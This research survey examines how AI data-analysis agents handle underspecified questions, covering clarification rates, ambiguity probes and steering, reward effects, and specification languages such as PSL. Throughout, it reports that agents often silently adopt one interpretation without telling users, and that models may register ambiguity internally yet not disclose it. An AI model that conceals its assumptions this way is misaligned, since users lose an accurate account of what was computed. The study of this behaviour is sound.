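GPT-5.4 asked for clarification more often than any other model in Su and Cardie's study when all the details were missing. When the researchers made only the technical terms vague, it asked in 9.5% of runs on two of the three benchmarks and never on the third. When only the scope was missing, which is closer to an ordinary data question, it asked at most 2% of the time. The highest "Assume" figures all come from one benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, so the kind of question seems to matter as much as the agent. A language model classified the responses, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 192.

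The results don't show a clear improvement with newer models. The tasks differ too much from Su and Cardie's for a direct comparison, and some agents in the "Assume" group may never have shown the user their assumption. In the Ambig-DS experiments, the same GPT-5.4 invited the user to correct its choice of target in 4% of runs.

The answers showed little sign that the agents had addressed a different question. When a question about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation no longer mentioned the operation, DR Tulu's answer shifted toward bleeding in the lungs, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the cited documents supported the claims about as well as before, so checking the citations would not have revealed the change to a reader.

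Responses that stated an assumption lost more quality than "Unaware" ones in three of the four conditions. This may be because agents notice a gap in the question mainly when it is large, and such questions are harder to answer well. Stating the assumption probably doesn't itself make the answer worse. The study scored each answer as given, so it doesn't measure how often a reader could have used the stated assumption to correct the agent.

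### Signals inside the model

The label "Unaware" describes what an agent wrote. The model might still register the ambiguity internally, and researchers look for such a signal with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, built their probes as follows:

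1. They fed the model a question, recorded the activations at layer 14 for every token (a word or piece of a word), and averaged them into one list of numbers, *h*.
2. They fitted a weight for each number, *w*, and a constant, *b*, so that σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) came out near 1 for ambiguous questions and near 0 for clear ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
3. They tested the fitted probe on questions it had not seen.

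They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets, AmbigQA and SituatedQA. SituatedQA contains questions whose answers depend on a time or place. They trained each probe on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions and tested it on 1,000 of each, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Probe accuracy, AmbigQA | Probe accuracy, SituatedQA | Neurons carrying most of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
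| Mistral 7B | 93% | 94% | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 95% | 3 |
| Gemma 7B | 95% | 97% | 1 |

A "neuron" here is one position in the list *h*. To find the important ones, Zhang and colleagues ranked positions by the size of their weights and added random noise to the top few until the probe's accuracy collapsed. In each model, this method found the same neurons for both datasets, and a probe using only those neurons did almost as well as one using them all.

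Question length could be a simpler explanation for part of this result. The clear questions are usually longer because they are rewrites of the ambiguous ones with a detail added, as when "Who was the president in 1989?" becomes "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" A probe could therefore separate the two groups partly by length, and averaging activations over tokens makes length easier to detect. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a few fixed dimensions have very large values at the first token of a text and sometimes at punctuation marks or short words such as "and". If such a dimension has a value of 300 at the first token and about 0 elsewhere, its average is 30 over ten tokens and 20 over fifteen.

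That paper lists 2070 as one such position in one of the models it examined, and 2070 is also the index of the neuron that Zhang and colleagues found in Mistral 7B. The match is a reason to repeat the test with clear and ambiguous questions of equal length, though it doesn't prove that the neuron tracks length. Zhang and colleagues checked their classifiers on 1,000 trivia questions, which are mostly clear, and the classifiers labeled 89% to 99% of them correctly. But trivia questions also tend to be long, so the classifiers could have been relying on length.

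Even a probe without this problem would show only that a classifier can extract the information, not that the model uses it when writing a reply. To test for use, Zhang and colleagues changed the activations while the model was running (a technique called steering). On 500 ambiguous questions that a model had always answered directly, they shifted only its one or three "ambiguity neurons". Llama then declined to answer or asked for clarification on 50% to 52% of the questions, Mistral on 18% to 24%, and Gemma on 12% to 13%. Shifting every neuron raised these rates to between 54% and 93%. The reverse shift turned some abstentions into direct answers, at rates similar to those for the one or three neurons.

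So those neurons can affect whether the model answers, but it is less clear that they do so by signaling ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues calculated the shift by comparing clear questions with ambiguous ones on which the model had abstained, so the shift mixes ambiguity with abstaining. They also compared the chosen neurons only with larger sets, not with randomly chosen neurons.

*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) studies impossible questions, such as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined. Models often answer such questions anyway, in this case with 0. In 11 models, a randomly chosen impossible prompt scored higher than a possible one along a single direction in the activations about 94% of the time. In the clearest cases, steering along that direction changed whether the model acknowledged the problem 33 to 52 percentage points more often than steering in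 a random direction.

The direction was almost perpendicular to the one that governs refusals of harmful requests. Du and Hu conclude that the models represent that a question is impossible, but that this signal isn't connected to the trained refusal mechanism. A similar disconnect could explain why a model answers a question it can recognize as underspecified. However, underspecified questions differ from impossible ones in having several valid answers rather than none, and Du and Hu warn against treating different kinds of unanswerable question as one.

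Two papers from November 2026 extend the steering work. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, a model correctly states that a question about the birth year of the "current Dalai Lama" is unambiguous. When steered toward ambiguity, it says the phrase could be slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title. Steering changed what the model said about ambiguity but made that statement less accurate.

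*AmbiSteer* (2026) examines models that handle both images and text. From the middle layers on, their activations indicate with at least 99% accuracy whether a response acknowledges an ambiguity or adopts one interpretation. This result is about differences between responses, so it doesn't show that a model detects ambiguity in a question before it answers.

### Rewards for direct answers

Su and Cardie suggest that training causes the gap between recognizing ambiguity and mentioning it. Developers train chat models partly on human ratings, and if raters prefer answers over clarifying questions, the model learns to answer. Dutta and colleagues make a similar claim, adding that standard training penalized models for not answering directly, but neither paper tests the idea.

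There is some evidence that graders would reward a silent guess. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) contains 173 underspecified questions about company accounts. Each has two correct figures, one for the "default" interpretation that a non-expert would assume and one for the interpretation the user intended. When GPT-4o could search the filings but not ask questions, 37.0% of its answers matched the default figure and 12.1% matched the intended one. It would therefore score about three times as high on a benchmark that accepts only the default figure as on one that accepts only the intended figure.

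Wang and colleagues also gave five people the question and the relevant passage, but not the user's intention, and asked which answer they would record as correct. They chose the default 66% of the time, and fewer than 8% reported noticing a second defensible answer. People who don't notice the ambiguity have no reason to rate a reply higher for mentioning it. However, these annotators were writing answer keys, not rating replies for training.

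Changing the reward changes this behavior. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained IntentRL, the model that did well on AMBROSIA. They rewarded it for covering more of the valid answers when a request was ambiguous and for leaving out needless alternatives when it was clear. The training needed only a list of valid answers to each request, and IntentRL covered more of them than the systems they compared it with.

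Wang and colleagues got a similar effect without a reward by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of good clarifying questions. On held-out questions, the model asked a clarifying question 100% of the time, up from 55%, and asked about the right kind of ambiguity 69% of the time, up from 25%. Then adding a reward through reinforcement learning made no clear difference.

These experiments show that models can learn to disclose or ask, but they don't show that ordinary training taught them not to. Giving a model the same underspecified questions before and after its training on human ratings could test this. Du and Hu made a similar comparison with impossible questions. The gap between recognizing that a question was impossible and refusing to answer it existed before the models were trained to follow instructions, and that training hardly changed it. At least for impossible questions,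 human ratings don't seem to have created the problem.

### Does the likeliest interpretation always win?

Another explanation is based on how models generate text. Dutta and colleagues argue that one interpretation will usually be slightly more likely than the others, and that the model will consistently choose it. They report no experiment testing this either.

Suppose that among people who ask which region has the worse returns problem, 55% mean refunds as a share of revenue, 30% mean the share of orders returned and 15% mean the number of returned orders. An agent that always assumes the first meaning will misread the other 45% of users. Picking an interpretation at random in those proportions would be worse, because it would match the user only 0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15² = 41.5% of the time. The most likely interpretation is therefore the best single guess, and the harm comes from not telling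 users that the question has other interpretations.

But a model doesn't choose among whole interpretations. It produces one token at a time, and the probability of a complete reply *y* to a question *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

The probability of an interpretation is the sum of this quantity over every reply that expresses it. Ordinary text generation never calculates that sum, so the likeliest token can lead to a less likely interpretation. Suppose the agent has reached the point in its query where it must write the measure:

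| Next token | Probability | Interpretation it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| `AVG` | 30% | Share of orders returned |
| `SUM` | 20% | Refunds as a share of revenue |
| `ROUND` | 20% | Refunds as a share of revenue |
| `100` | 15% | Refunds as a share of revenue |
| `COUNT` | 15% | Number of returned orders |

The tokens that begin a query for refunds as a share of revenue have a combined probability of 55%, but `AVG` is the most likely single token. An agent that always takes the most likely token will compute the share of orders, because the rest of the query follows from that token. A model that reasons in writing before it produces a query can compare interpretations, but it may leave that comparison out of its reply. Many systems choose tokens partly at random, so they can interpret the same question differently on different runs.

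Experiments suggest that models strongly prefer some interpretations, but not that they always choose the same one. In the AMBROSIA tests, for example, Llama 3-70B heavily favored some interpretations over others. GPT-4o's answers in *FinInteract* matched the default interpretation about three times as often as the intended one, but half of them matched neither. The default also isn't always the obvious choice. For Meta's operating income, Wang and colleagues list one business segment's $62.87 billion as the default and the whole company's $46.75 billion as the intended figure, though many readers would expect the reverse.

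The wording of a request also affects the answer. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) translated requests through a series of languages and back into English to change the phrasing while trying to keep the meaning. They then measured how much of the variation in each model's answers came from differences in what the user wanted, differences in phrasing, and randomness between runs. If a model fully understood its users, its answers would vary with what they wanted and not with how they phrased it.

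Kunievsky and Evans tested five models from the Llama and Gemma families. The larger models generally responded more to what the user wanted, but the gains were uneven and often modest. Larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing. The study didn't use underspecified data questions, but its results suggest that rewording a question could change which interpretation an agent chooses.

None of this explains the silence. An agent can choose the likeliest interpretation and still add a sentence that names it.

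### What the agent doesn't know and never hears

Agents often have to guess because the information that would settle the question isn't in the data. Wang and colleagues tested this directly in *FinInteract*. When they told the models which interpretation the user intended, for example that the question was about consolidated results for 2023, five models answered between 90% and 95% of the questions correctly. With search alone, the same five answered between 0% and 36% correctly. The added text never contained the answer, so the models could find the right figure once they knew which one to look for. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, notes about the data also raised an agent's accuracy, by 19 points.

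Dutta and colleagues came across the same problem while building their benchmark. They extracted 2,398 question-and-answer pairs from published articles and had an agent write code that reproduced each answer from the article's data. The agent succeeded for 1,420. In most of the failures, either the data had changed since publication or the published claim didn't follow directly from the data files, possibly because its author had used outside knowledge.

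Agents seem to fill in missing information from what they learned in training. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* found that removing the scope from a question generally increased the share of search terms that did not come from the question, earlier searches or documents already found. The study interpreted these terms as a sign that the agent was using its general knowledge. Similarly, an agent that lacks a company's definition of an active user may apply one that is common elsewhere.

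Missing knowledge can also help explain why an agent doesn't state its interpretation, because it can't disclose a choice it hasn't identified. For nine of the questions in *FinInteract*, the answer depends on an accounting rule about when revenue counts as earned. General Electric's total revenue, for example, is $67.95 billion, but only $26.79 billion of that is recognized at a single point in time. No model in that comparison asked about this distinction, and neither did two human annotators. Nine questions are too few to generalize from, and a question about "revenues" would rarely mean the smaller figure.

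A wrong interpretation also doesn't produce an error that the agent could react to. When Dutta and colleagues were building their benchmark, their code-writing agent could choose the wrong threshold for "low-budget" in the question about horror films and still produce code that ran normally. Catching the mistake required a reviewer agent that knew the published correlation, −0.1259. The reviewer noticed that the result didn't match and suggested trying another threshold, and the first agent then found one that worked.

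In ordinary use, no reviewer already knows the answer, so an agent that finds a plausible correlation has no reason to recheck it. This follows from how such agents work, but none of these studies measures how many silent misreadings result. Better feedback would mainly help the agent choose the right interpretation, rather than make it tell the user which one it chose.

### Code has no place for the objective

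An agent that goes straight from question to code never has to state in words what it is trying to find out. For the returns question, it might write:

`SELECT region, AVG(returned) FROM orders GROUP BY region`

This query specifies the measure and the comparison, but it doesn't show whether the goal was to find faulty goods or lost revenue. Because it has no date condition, its scope is every order in the table, including those from years ago. A reader who wanted last quarter's figures would have to notice that the date condition is missing.

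Two sets of results suggest that models ask for clarification more often when the format gives them that option. In Su and Cardie's study, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 0.5% of ambiguous questions when told to answer directly. In *FinInteract*, where asking the user was one of three possible actions, GPT-4o asked in 99.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 98.8%, though some smaller models asked far less often. The two studies used different questions, and all of those in *FinInteract* were underspecified, so the results don't show whether the models would also have asked needless questions about clear ones.

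Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, changed the format more directly by having the agent report two numbers at each step, one for its confidence in the next action and one for its uncertainty about whether the request was complete. An existing method has the agent report only a single confidence number. The agents carried out requests in a simulated online shop and a simulated household, and half of the requests lacked necessary details. If the agent's uncertainty about the request reached a set threshold, the program made it ask the user for clarification.

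Matsnev scored the agents with F1, which is high only if an agent asks about most of the incomplete requests and few of the complete ones. Averaged over five models, including GPT-5.1, the separate number raised F1 in the household tasks by 73% over the existing method. It also gave the best score for all five models in the shop simulation. Part of this gain may come from the rule that forced the agent to ask, rather than from the extra number. Neither simulation involved data analysis, so we don't yet know whether requiring a data-analysis agent to fill in a field for its objective or scope would help it identify more of its own choices.

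## What does a specification written before execution contain, and how is it run?

For the retailer's question, "Which region has the worse returns problem?", a specification needs only four fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Amount refunded ÷ revenue |
| Rows included | All orders |
| Grouping | Region |
| Comparison | Region with the highest value |

To run this specification, a program totals each region's refunds and its revenue, divides refunds by revenue, and reports the region with the higher ratio. The ratio is 12% for North and 6% for South, so the program reports North. If someone changes only the measure, to "orders returned ÷ orders", the program gets 8% for North and 10% for South, and reports South.

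The field for rows must be filled in, so an omission such as a missing date condition is easier to see there than in a query. If the entry is "all orders", a reader who wanted last quarter's figures may object.

Each entry also needs a fixed meaning. Suppose a region has two orders, one for $900 with no refund and one for $100 with a full refund. Dividing total refunds by total revenue gives 10%, but averaging the refunded share of each order gives 50%. Both calculations fit the phrase "refunds as a share of revenue", so the designers of a specification language must decide which one the entry means.

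### A grammar drawn from published systems

In *PRAXA*, Gathani, Li and colleagues (2025) used research papers to develop such definitions for what-if analysis, in which a user changes the inputs to a predictive model and observes the predicted outcome. They searched visualization and human–computer interaction venues by keyword and found 612 papers from 2014 to 2024. After screening these and checking reference lists, they had 141. They excluded seven surveys and broke down the analyses in the other 134 papers into the variables, the model connecting them, and the sequence of user actions and system responses.

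Researchers use many names for a few structures. In "inverse modeling", "goal inversion" and "counterfactual reasoning", the user sets a desired outcome and the system searches for inputs that produce it. But "scenario analysis" can refer to several procedures, so the wording of a what-if question often doesn't determine the analysis.

The resulting grammar, PRAXA, builds every what-if analysis from data, a model, and six pairs of user action and system response:

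| User action | System response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Transform | Leave out economic indicators that the business can't influence |
| Derive | Expand | Create a new column, income minus expenses |
| Perturb | Rerun | Cut the price by 10% and predict sales again |
| Constrain | Optimize | Find the best chance of loan approval for amounts between $25,000 and $40,000 |
| Reweight | Retrain | Change how much price and mileage count in a ranking of cars |
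| Compare | Generate | Set predicted carbon emissions for several types of vehicle side by side |

Praxa Specification Language (PSL) expresses this grammar in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. The grammar's coverage depends on the papers it was based on, and Gathani and colleagues caution that it may miss analyses used in fields such as operations research.

### The fields of PSL

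In their later study of what-if interfaces, Gathani and colleagues explain PSL with a question about a bank: how would churn change if customers with one product had two instead, and if complaints fell by half? Churn means customers leaving. In simplified form, the specification contains:

| Field | Entry for this question | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| `dataset` | Bank Customer Attrition | Which data to use |
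| `outputVariable` | `Exited` | Which column stands for "churn" |
| `objective` | Minimize | Whether the outcome should fall, rise or reach a target |
| `model` | Random forest classifier | How to predict the outcome from the other columns |
| `scope` | None, so all customers | Which rows the analysis covers |
| `experiment` | Point sensitivity: for customers with one product, change it to two; reduce complaints by 50% | The type of analysis and the changes to test |

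A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. The classifier version suits this question because `Exited` has only two values, though logistic regression would also work. "Point sensitivity" means testing specific changes rather than a range of values. The question doesn't state an objective, so "minimize" records an assumption that the bank wants to keep its customers, which is safe in this case.

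The condition "customers with one product" belongs in the experiment, where it limits who receives the change. All other customers stay in the data, and the result covers everyone. Moving the condition to the scope would barely change the specification's wording but would give a very different analysis, because PSL's compiler drops all rows outside the scope before it trains the model. A model trained only on customers with one product cannot learn the effect of a second, so changing one to two would not affect its predictions. The bank would conclude that a second product makes no difference to churn.

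Other types of experiment need other entries. A search for inputs that achieve a desired outcome can include constraints, such as a spending limit. A ranking of the most influential variables has an entry called `top`, which sets how many to show. In the 2025 paper, Gathani and colleagues describe how a model could misread "top three" and write −3 instead of 3. The specification would be wrong by only a minus sign, and the resulting chart would look normal but show the three least influential variables.

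PSL can also chain experiments. A user could search for the price that maximizes sales, then test how much sales change if the price moves slightly. None of the systems in the 134 papers supported this as one continuous process.

### From the question to the screen

In the workflow that Gathani and colleagues built around PSL, the language model writes the specification but does not run it. The model first assigns the question to one of 11 types of what-if analysis, by majority vote over three predictions. It then receives that type with its definition, a description of the data, PSL's schema (the rules for which fields and entries it allows) and two to four worked examples, and writes the specification. The models got only about half of these specifications right on the first attempt, so the specifications are worth checking before they are run.

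The compiler then takes over:

1. It reads the fields and checks them against the schema. If a required entry is missing, such as the target in a goal-seeking experiment, it names the faulty field and stops before computing anything.
2. It fills in defaults for optional entries that the model left out.
3. It removes the rows outside the scope.
4. It trains the predictive model on the remaining rows.
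5. It runs the experiment. For the churn question, it changes the products and complaints and predicts again which customers will leave.
6. It draws the interface by fixed rules. Point sensitivity gets a bar chart and a range of values gets a line chart, with sliders for numbers and drop-down menus for categories.

When the user moves a slider, the program updates the specification and reruns the analysis, so the two still match.

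The schema check validates only the form of a specification, so it doesn't catch errors in meaning. If the user asked for the maximum and the specification contains "minimize", it still passes the check and the compiler carries it out.

Because these steps never vary, each element on the screen traces back to a field in the specification. If a user asks about customers in France and the chart covers the whole bank, they can look for the error in the scope field, whereas with direct generation it could be anywhere in the code.

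A fixed compiler also lets its designers get a procedure right once, instead of relying on a language model to write it correctly each time. In one example, a company wants to know how much paid views and Google impressions must rise to push sales past $950,000. The question covers only one division, in weeks with fewer than 15,000 affiliate impressions. When GPT-5 wrote the interface directly, its code used the 15,000 limit to set the starting values but trained the predictive model on all of the division's weeks. The code then tried only a coarse grid of increases, and predicted sales barely changed across it. The interface reported that the target was out of reach and that $933,027 was the best possible result. The compiler, given a specification of the same question, found increases with predicted sales of $1,253,612.

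The poor search was an implementation error, but training on all the weeks, rather than only those below the limit, is more debatable. It gives the model more data, and an analyst with few weeks below the limit might reasonably do the same. PSL's compiler always trains on only those weeks, which makes it consistent, but its designers made this choice for every user in advance.

Deterministic compilation doesn't guarantee identical or correct results. A random forest trains on random samples, so its figures repeat exactly only if the compiler fixes the random seed. The language model may write a different specification the next time someone asks the same question, and a wrong specification gives the same wrong analysis every time. Running a specification faithfully also doesn't show that a predicted change is a causal effect. If customers with two products have tended to stay, a churn model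 may predict less churn among customers who are sold a second product, even if the sale wouldn't make them stay.

### Plans, assumptions, queries and formulas

PSL is one of several ways to state an interpretation. They differ in who can read the statement, what it can express and whether the computer runs it.

The easiest to read is ordinary language. Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, first watched 15 people analyze data with ChatGPT and found that 36 of their 301 prompts corrected an assumption the AI had made. They then built two systems on GPT-4 Turbo that display such assumptions for editing:

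- **Phasewise** lists the columns it considers relevant, with assumptions under each one about matters such as units or data types, and adds assumptions about the output. From these it writes a numbered plan in plain language, and then the code.
- **Stepwise** splits the task into smaller goals. For each goal it pairs assumptions with the actions that follow from them, writes and runs the code for that part, and proposes the next goal.

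For the returns question, such a list might include "rank regions by refunds as a share of revenue", which the head of finance could correct without technical training. The model then reads the edited list or plan and writes separate code for the computer to run. That code may depart from the text, so confirming that the two match still means checking the code.

An SQL query removes that gap because the database executes the same text that the user can inspect. SQL can also express almost any selection or summary of the data. But readers must know SQL, and even those who do can find a long query hard to check.

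A declarative formula is easier to read but can express less. Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026), in *Metadata-Driven AI*, compare it with ordinary code, using a table of 10,000 reports of aircraft striking wildlife. The user asks which five species caused the highest total damage cost and how many strikes each accounts for. A language model that sees only a description of the table can answer with a short JavaScript program, which loops through the rows, adds up costs and strikes for each species, sorts the totals and keeps the top five. Alternatively, it can fill in a formula like this one:

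```
{ "groupBy": "Wildlife Species",
  "measures": { "strikes": "count",
                "cost": { "sum": "Cost Total $" } },
  "orderBy": "cost", "limit": 5 }
```

A function that the application's developers wrote once then carries out the formula. The function never executes code from the model, so it doesn't need the isolated environment that the JavaScript program requires. A formula can use only the operations the function supports, while a JavaScript program can combine calculations, calls to outside services and maps in any way the programming language allows. Pawlak and colleagues suggest using formulas for routine questions and programs where flexibility matters. An application can store either one and run it on next year's reports without calling the language model again.

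In the bird-strike answer, Canada geese rank first, at $15.4 million over 190 strikes, but second and third are "unidentified" large and medium birds, which aren't species. The formula groups by a column called Wildlife Species, which seems right. To catch the problem before running the formula, a reader would have to know that the column contains such entries and notice that the formula doesn't exclude them.

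| Form | Who can read it | What it can express | Does the computer run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-language plan | Anyone who knows the subject | Anything, including vague steps | No, the model writes separate code |
| Editable assumptions | Anyone who knows the subject and the columns | Any assumption the model or user thinks to list | No, the model writes separate code |
| SQL query | People who know SQL | Almost any selection or summary of a database | Yes, in the database |
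| Declarative formula | People who can follow a few named fields | Only what the fixed function supports | Yes, through the fixed function |
| PSL | The same, with some knowledge of predictive models | 11 types of what-if analysis | Yes, through the compiler |

The judgments about readers are inferences from the form of each statement. Gathani and colleagues did not test whether end users can read and correct PSL.

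### Earlier interfaces and current products

Database interfaces that accept questions in English, and can ask for clarification, date from the 1970s. *DBMSs Should Talk Back Too* (2009) argued that databases should also translate in the other direction, describing an SQL query in ordinary language before running it so that the user can check that it captures the intended meaning. The paper noted that this matters more as queries grow more complicated. It also noted that natural descriptions are difficult to produce because the same query can be written in several equivalent ways in SQL, and the description has to sound natural whichever version the user wrote. *SQLucid* (2024) also lets the user edit the explanation and shows the query's intermediate results alongside it.

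*When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?* (Zhu, 2026) describes Tisane, a statistical tool in which, as with PSL, the user's statements determine the analysis. Researchers state how their variables relate and how they measured them, and Tisane derives the structure of a statistical model, including components the researchers might not know how to specify. Its successor, rTisane, helps them put unstated assumptions into words.

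Charting tools brought restatement to business users. Microsoft lists it among the aids in Power BI's Q&A feature, which turns typed questions into charts. Microsoft announced in December 2025 that it would retire Q&A a year later. Microsoft's newer assistant, Copilot, has a panel called "How Copilot arrived at this". The panel shows the fields, measures and filters behind a chart, according to SumProduct's *How Copilot Arrived at This* (2025).

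The AI analyst Spotter shows more of the query itself. According to ThoughtSpot's *Validate Spotter*, every answer comes with a simplified version of the query, with calculations in green, groupings in blue and filters in gray. Users can edit these parts directly in ThoughtSpot. In one example, a question about monthly jacket sales "in the southern region this year" produces the filter `region='south'`. The documentation notes that this filter leaves out the southwest. In Guidewire's *Use Spotter for an AI answer*, written for insurance staff, a question about claims in the state of Ohio produces the filter `Loss Location County = 'Ohio'`.

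A restatement in full sentences can be less revealing. MicroStrategy's *View AI Interpretation* describes a window, opened from an answer, that restates the user's question. One sample question asks how many Friday flights in 2010 were late for the airline "with the highest on-time rate". The restatement repeats that phrase, so it doesn't show whether the rate covers Fridays, the whole of 2010 or every year in the data. The window also explains how the agent grouped and ranked the data and can show the SQL, and a user may need those details to tell which flights the rate covers.

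Spotter and MicroStrategy's agent present their interpretations with a finished answer, while Snowflake's Cortex Analyst allows an earlier check. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst REST API*, the service replies to a question with an SQL query and text that can begin "We interpreted your question as". If the question is ambiguous and the service can't produce a query, it suggests more precise questions. Because the reply contains the query but not its results, a company building on the service could show users the interpretation and wait for their approval before running the query.

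## Does writing the specification first make misreadings easier to find and repair?

The most direct evidence comes from two studies of what-if interfaces by Gathani and colleagues. In one, language models built a working interface directly from a question. In the other, the models wrote a specification in PSL, and the researchers measured how often the specifications were wrong and whether models could detect and correct the errors.

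Both studies use the same 405 questions about five public datasets on subjects such as bank customers, marketing emails and media spending. The researchers wrote 181 of the questions and had GPT-4o generate the other 224. Two annotators then agreed on a ground-truth intent for each question, with six components: the rows to include (scope), the outcome variable, the changes to the inputs, the constraints, the objective and the type of analysis.

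### Errors in directly generated interfaces

GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each received the same 150 questions and the column names and types. For each question, they had to write a program that trained a random forest and displayed its predictions with sliders, menus and a chart. The researchers revised the prompt on a separate set of questions until routine coding faults disappeared, then left it unchanged, so that the test would measure how the models understood a question rather than how well they avoided such faults.

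Even so, Claude produced no working interface for 17.3% of the questions, GPT-5 for 20.7% and GPT-4o for 44.7%. A user would notice those failures. Among the interfaces that did work, 35.5% of Claude's (44 of 124) and 81.9% of GPT-4o's (68 of 83) differed from the ground-truth intent on at least one component, with GPT-5 in between. Claude therefore produced a working interface that matched on every component for 80 of the 150 questions, and GPT-4o for only 15.

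The models had the most trouble with objectives and constraints. Individual models got the objective wrong in up to 77.5% of the questions that had one, and the constraints wrong in up to 58.2%. These rates include programs that crashed, because their code still showed which analysis the model had attempted.

A language model scored each program and its output against the ground-truth intent. One researcher independently scored 40 interfaces and agreed with the model on 216 of 240 judgments (90%). Agreement was lowest for the objective, at 80%, and Gathani and colleagues advise caution about those rates.

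Another reason for caution is that the judge was inconsistent about which questions had an objective. All three models answered the same questions, so the number with an objective should be the same for each, but the judge counted 80 for Claude, 102 for GPT-5 and 131 for GPT-4o.

The paper's own examples also show that a mismatch isn't always a mistake:

| Question, shortened | Ground-truth intent | What the model's code did |
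|---|---|---|
| What levels of two purchase variables would bring customers with PhDs to an 85% response rate? | Maximize the response rate | GPT-5 varied both inputs and reported where the predicted rate crossed 85% |
| With income of at most $75,000 and fewer than 8 catalog purchases, what are the optimal settings for other spending? | Maximize the response to a campaign | GPT-4o and Claude maximized total spending |
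| How can the bank reduce attrition without infeasible changes, such as drastically increasing a customer's age? | Change age by at most 5 years and tenure by at most 3 | GPT-5 and GPT-4o set no limits |
| In weeks with high promotional activity, do affiliate or paid views matter more for sales? | Use the weeks in the top quarter for sales | Claude used the weeks in the top quarter for advertising impressions |

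The question about attrition rules out drastic changes to age, so code that allows them is wrong, although the annotators chose the five-year limit themselves. The question about optimal spending doesn't specify what to optimize. If a user wanted more responses to the campaign and the agent optimized something else, it would have silently misread the question.

The other two mismatches are easier to defend. Code that finds where the prediction reaches 85% does answer the question of how to reach 85%. "High promotional activity" sounds more like heavy advertising than high sales, so Claude's interpretation is arguably better than the official one.

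Claude's interface showed its interpretation in a label that gave the threshold as 1,340,852 impressions. Gathani and colleagues argue that the user still couldn't tell that Claude had substituted a different set of weeks. But a user who meant high-sales weeks could learn from the label that the interface had selected weeks by advertising impressions. Direct generation can therefore disclose an interpretation, though the prompt's format doesn't guarantee that it will.

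### Errors in specifications

In the specification study, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a PSL specification for all 405 questions. Of the 1,215 specifications, 637 (52.42%) matched the ground truth and 578 contained at least one error. According to the paper, 58 of the incorrect specifications failed to compile and the other 520 ran.

The split between those two groups may be slightly off, but either way most incorrect specifications produced an interface. The paper lists confusion between the `target` and `value` entries among the errors that prevent a specification from running, and counts 83 cases. If each case was a separate specification that failed to compile, at most 495 of the incorrect specifications ran.

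The errors that prevented compilation included malformed JSON, duplicated or missing blocks, and entries in the wrong place. The errors in specifications that ran fall into five categories:

| What was wrong | What the question asked | What the specification contained |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Increase an email's "subject hotness" score by 0.5 | Set the score to 0.5 |
| Variables | Show the effect on both overall views and sales | Sales as the only outcome |
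| Objective or constraints | Keep affiliate impressions below 15,000 a week | No such limit |
| Scope | Analyze transactional emails | No scope, so all emails |
| Other entries | Show the most predictive variables | `top` set to −5, which shows the least predictive ones |

The interfaces built from these specifications looked just like correct ones. Gathani and colleagues acknowledge that writing a specification didn't stop the models from misreading questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 53% of questions fully right by direct generation, and about the same share of specifications were correct, though the two figures come from different scoring methods.

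The specification makes errors easier to locate because each one is in a named field. This advantage comes from the format, so it holds whatever the exact error rates are, provided someone compares the fields with the question.

### Can a model find the error?

If models could do that comparison reliably, the user wouldn't have to. Gathani and colleagues gave models a question, a description of the data, PSL's schema and the specification, and asked whether it contained any error. Three people judged the same specifications, and the majority view counted as correct. The paper reports these counts:

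| | People found an error | People found no error |
|---|---|---|
| Model reported an error | 145 | 87 |
| Model reported no error | 70 | 103 |

The paper gives 64.06% as both the models' accuracy and the share of specifications they flagged, but the table puts their accuracy at 61.2% (248 of 405) and the share they flagged at 57.3%. The paper also gives 44.43% as the share that people flagged, while the table puts it at 53.1%.

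A checker that always gives the same answer will often be right, so the models' accuracy needs to be compared with that baseline. If people flagged 44.43% of specifications, always answering "no error" would be right 55.6% of the time. With the counts in the table, always answering "error" would be right 53.1% of the time. Either way, the models did only about eight percentage points better than a fixed answer.

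Cohen's kappa builds a similar correction into a measure of agreement. It is defined as

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both sides assigned labels independently, each at its own usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the counts above:

1. The observed agreement is 0.612.
2. By chance, both sides would report an error in 0.573 × 0.531 of cases and no error in 0.427 × 0.469, which adds up to 0.504.
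3. Kappa is therefore (0.612 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504), or about 0.218.

The paper reports the same value, so the kappa matches the table even though the reported accuracy doesn't. By comparison, kappa was about 0.85 for the judge that scored the directly generated interfaces. That judge had the ground-truth intent to compare with, while the specification checkers had only the question.

Gathani and colleagues suggest using models as "high-recall" screeners, which would catch most errors and leave people to dismiss the false alarms. These models missed about a third of the specifications that people considered wrong (70 of 215) and flagged almost half of the correct ones. A user who read only the flagged specifications would save some work but miss many errors.

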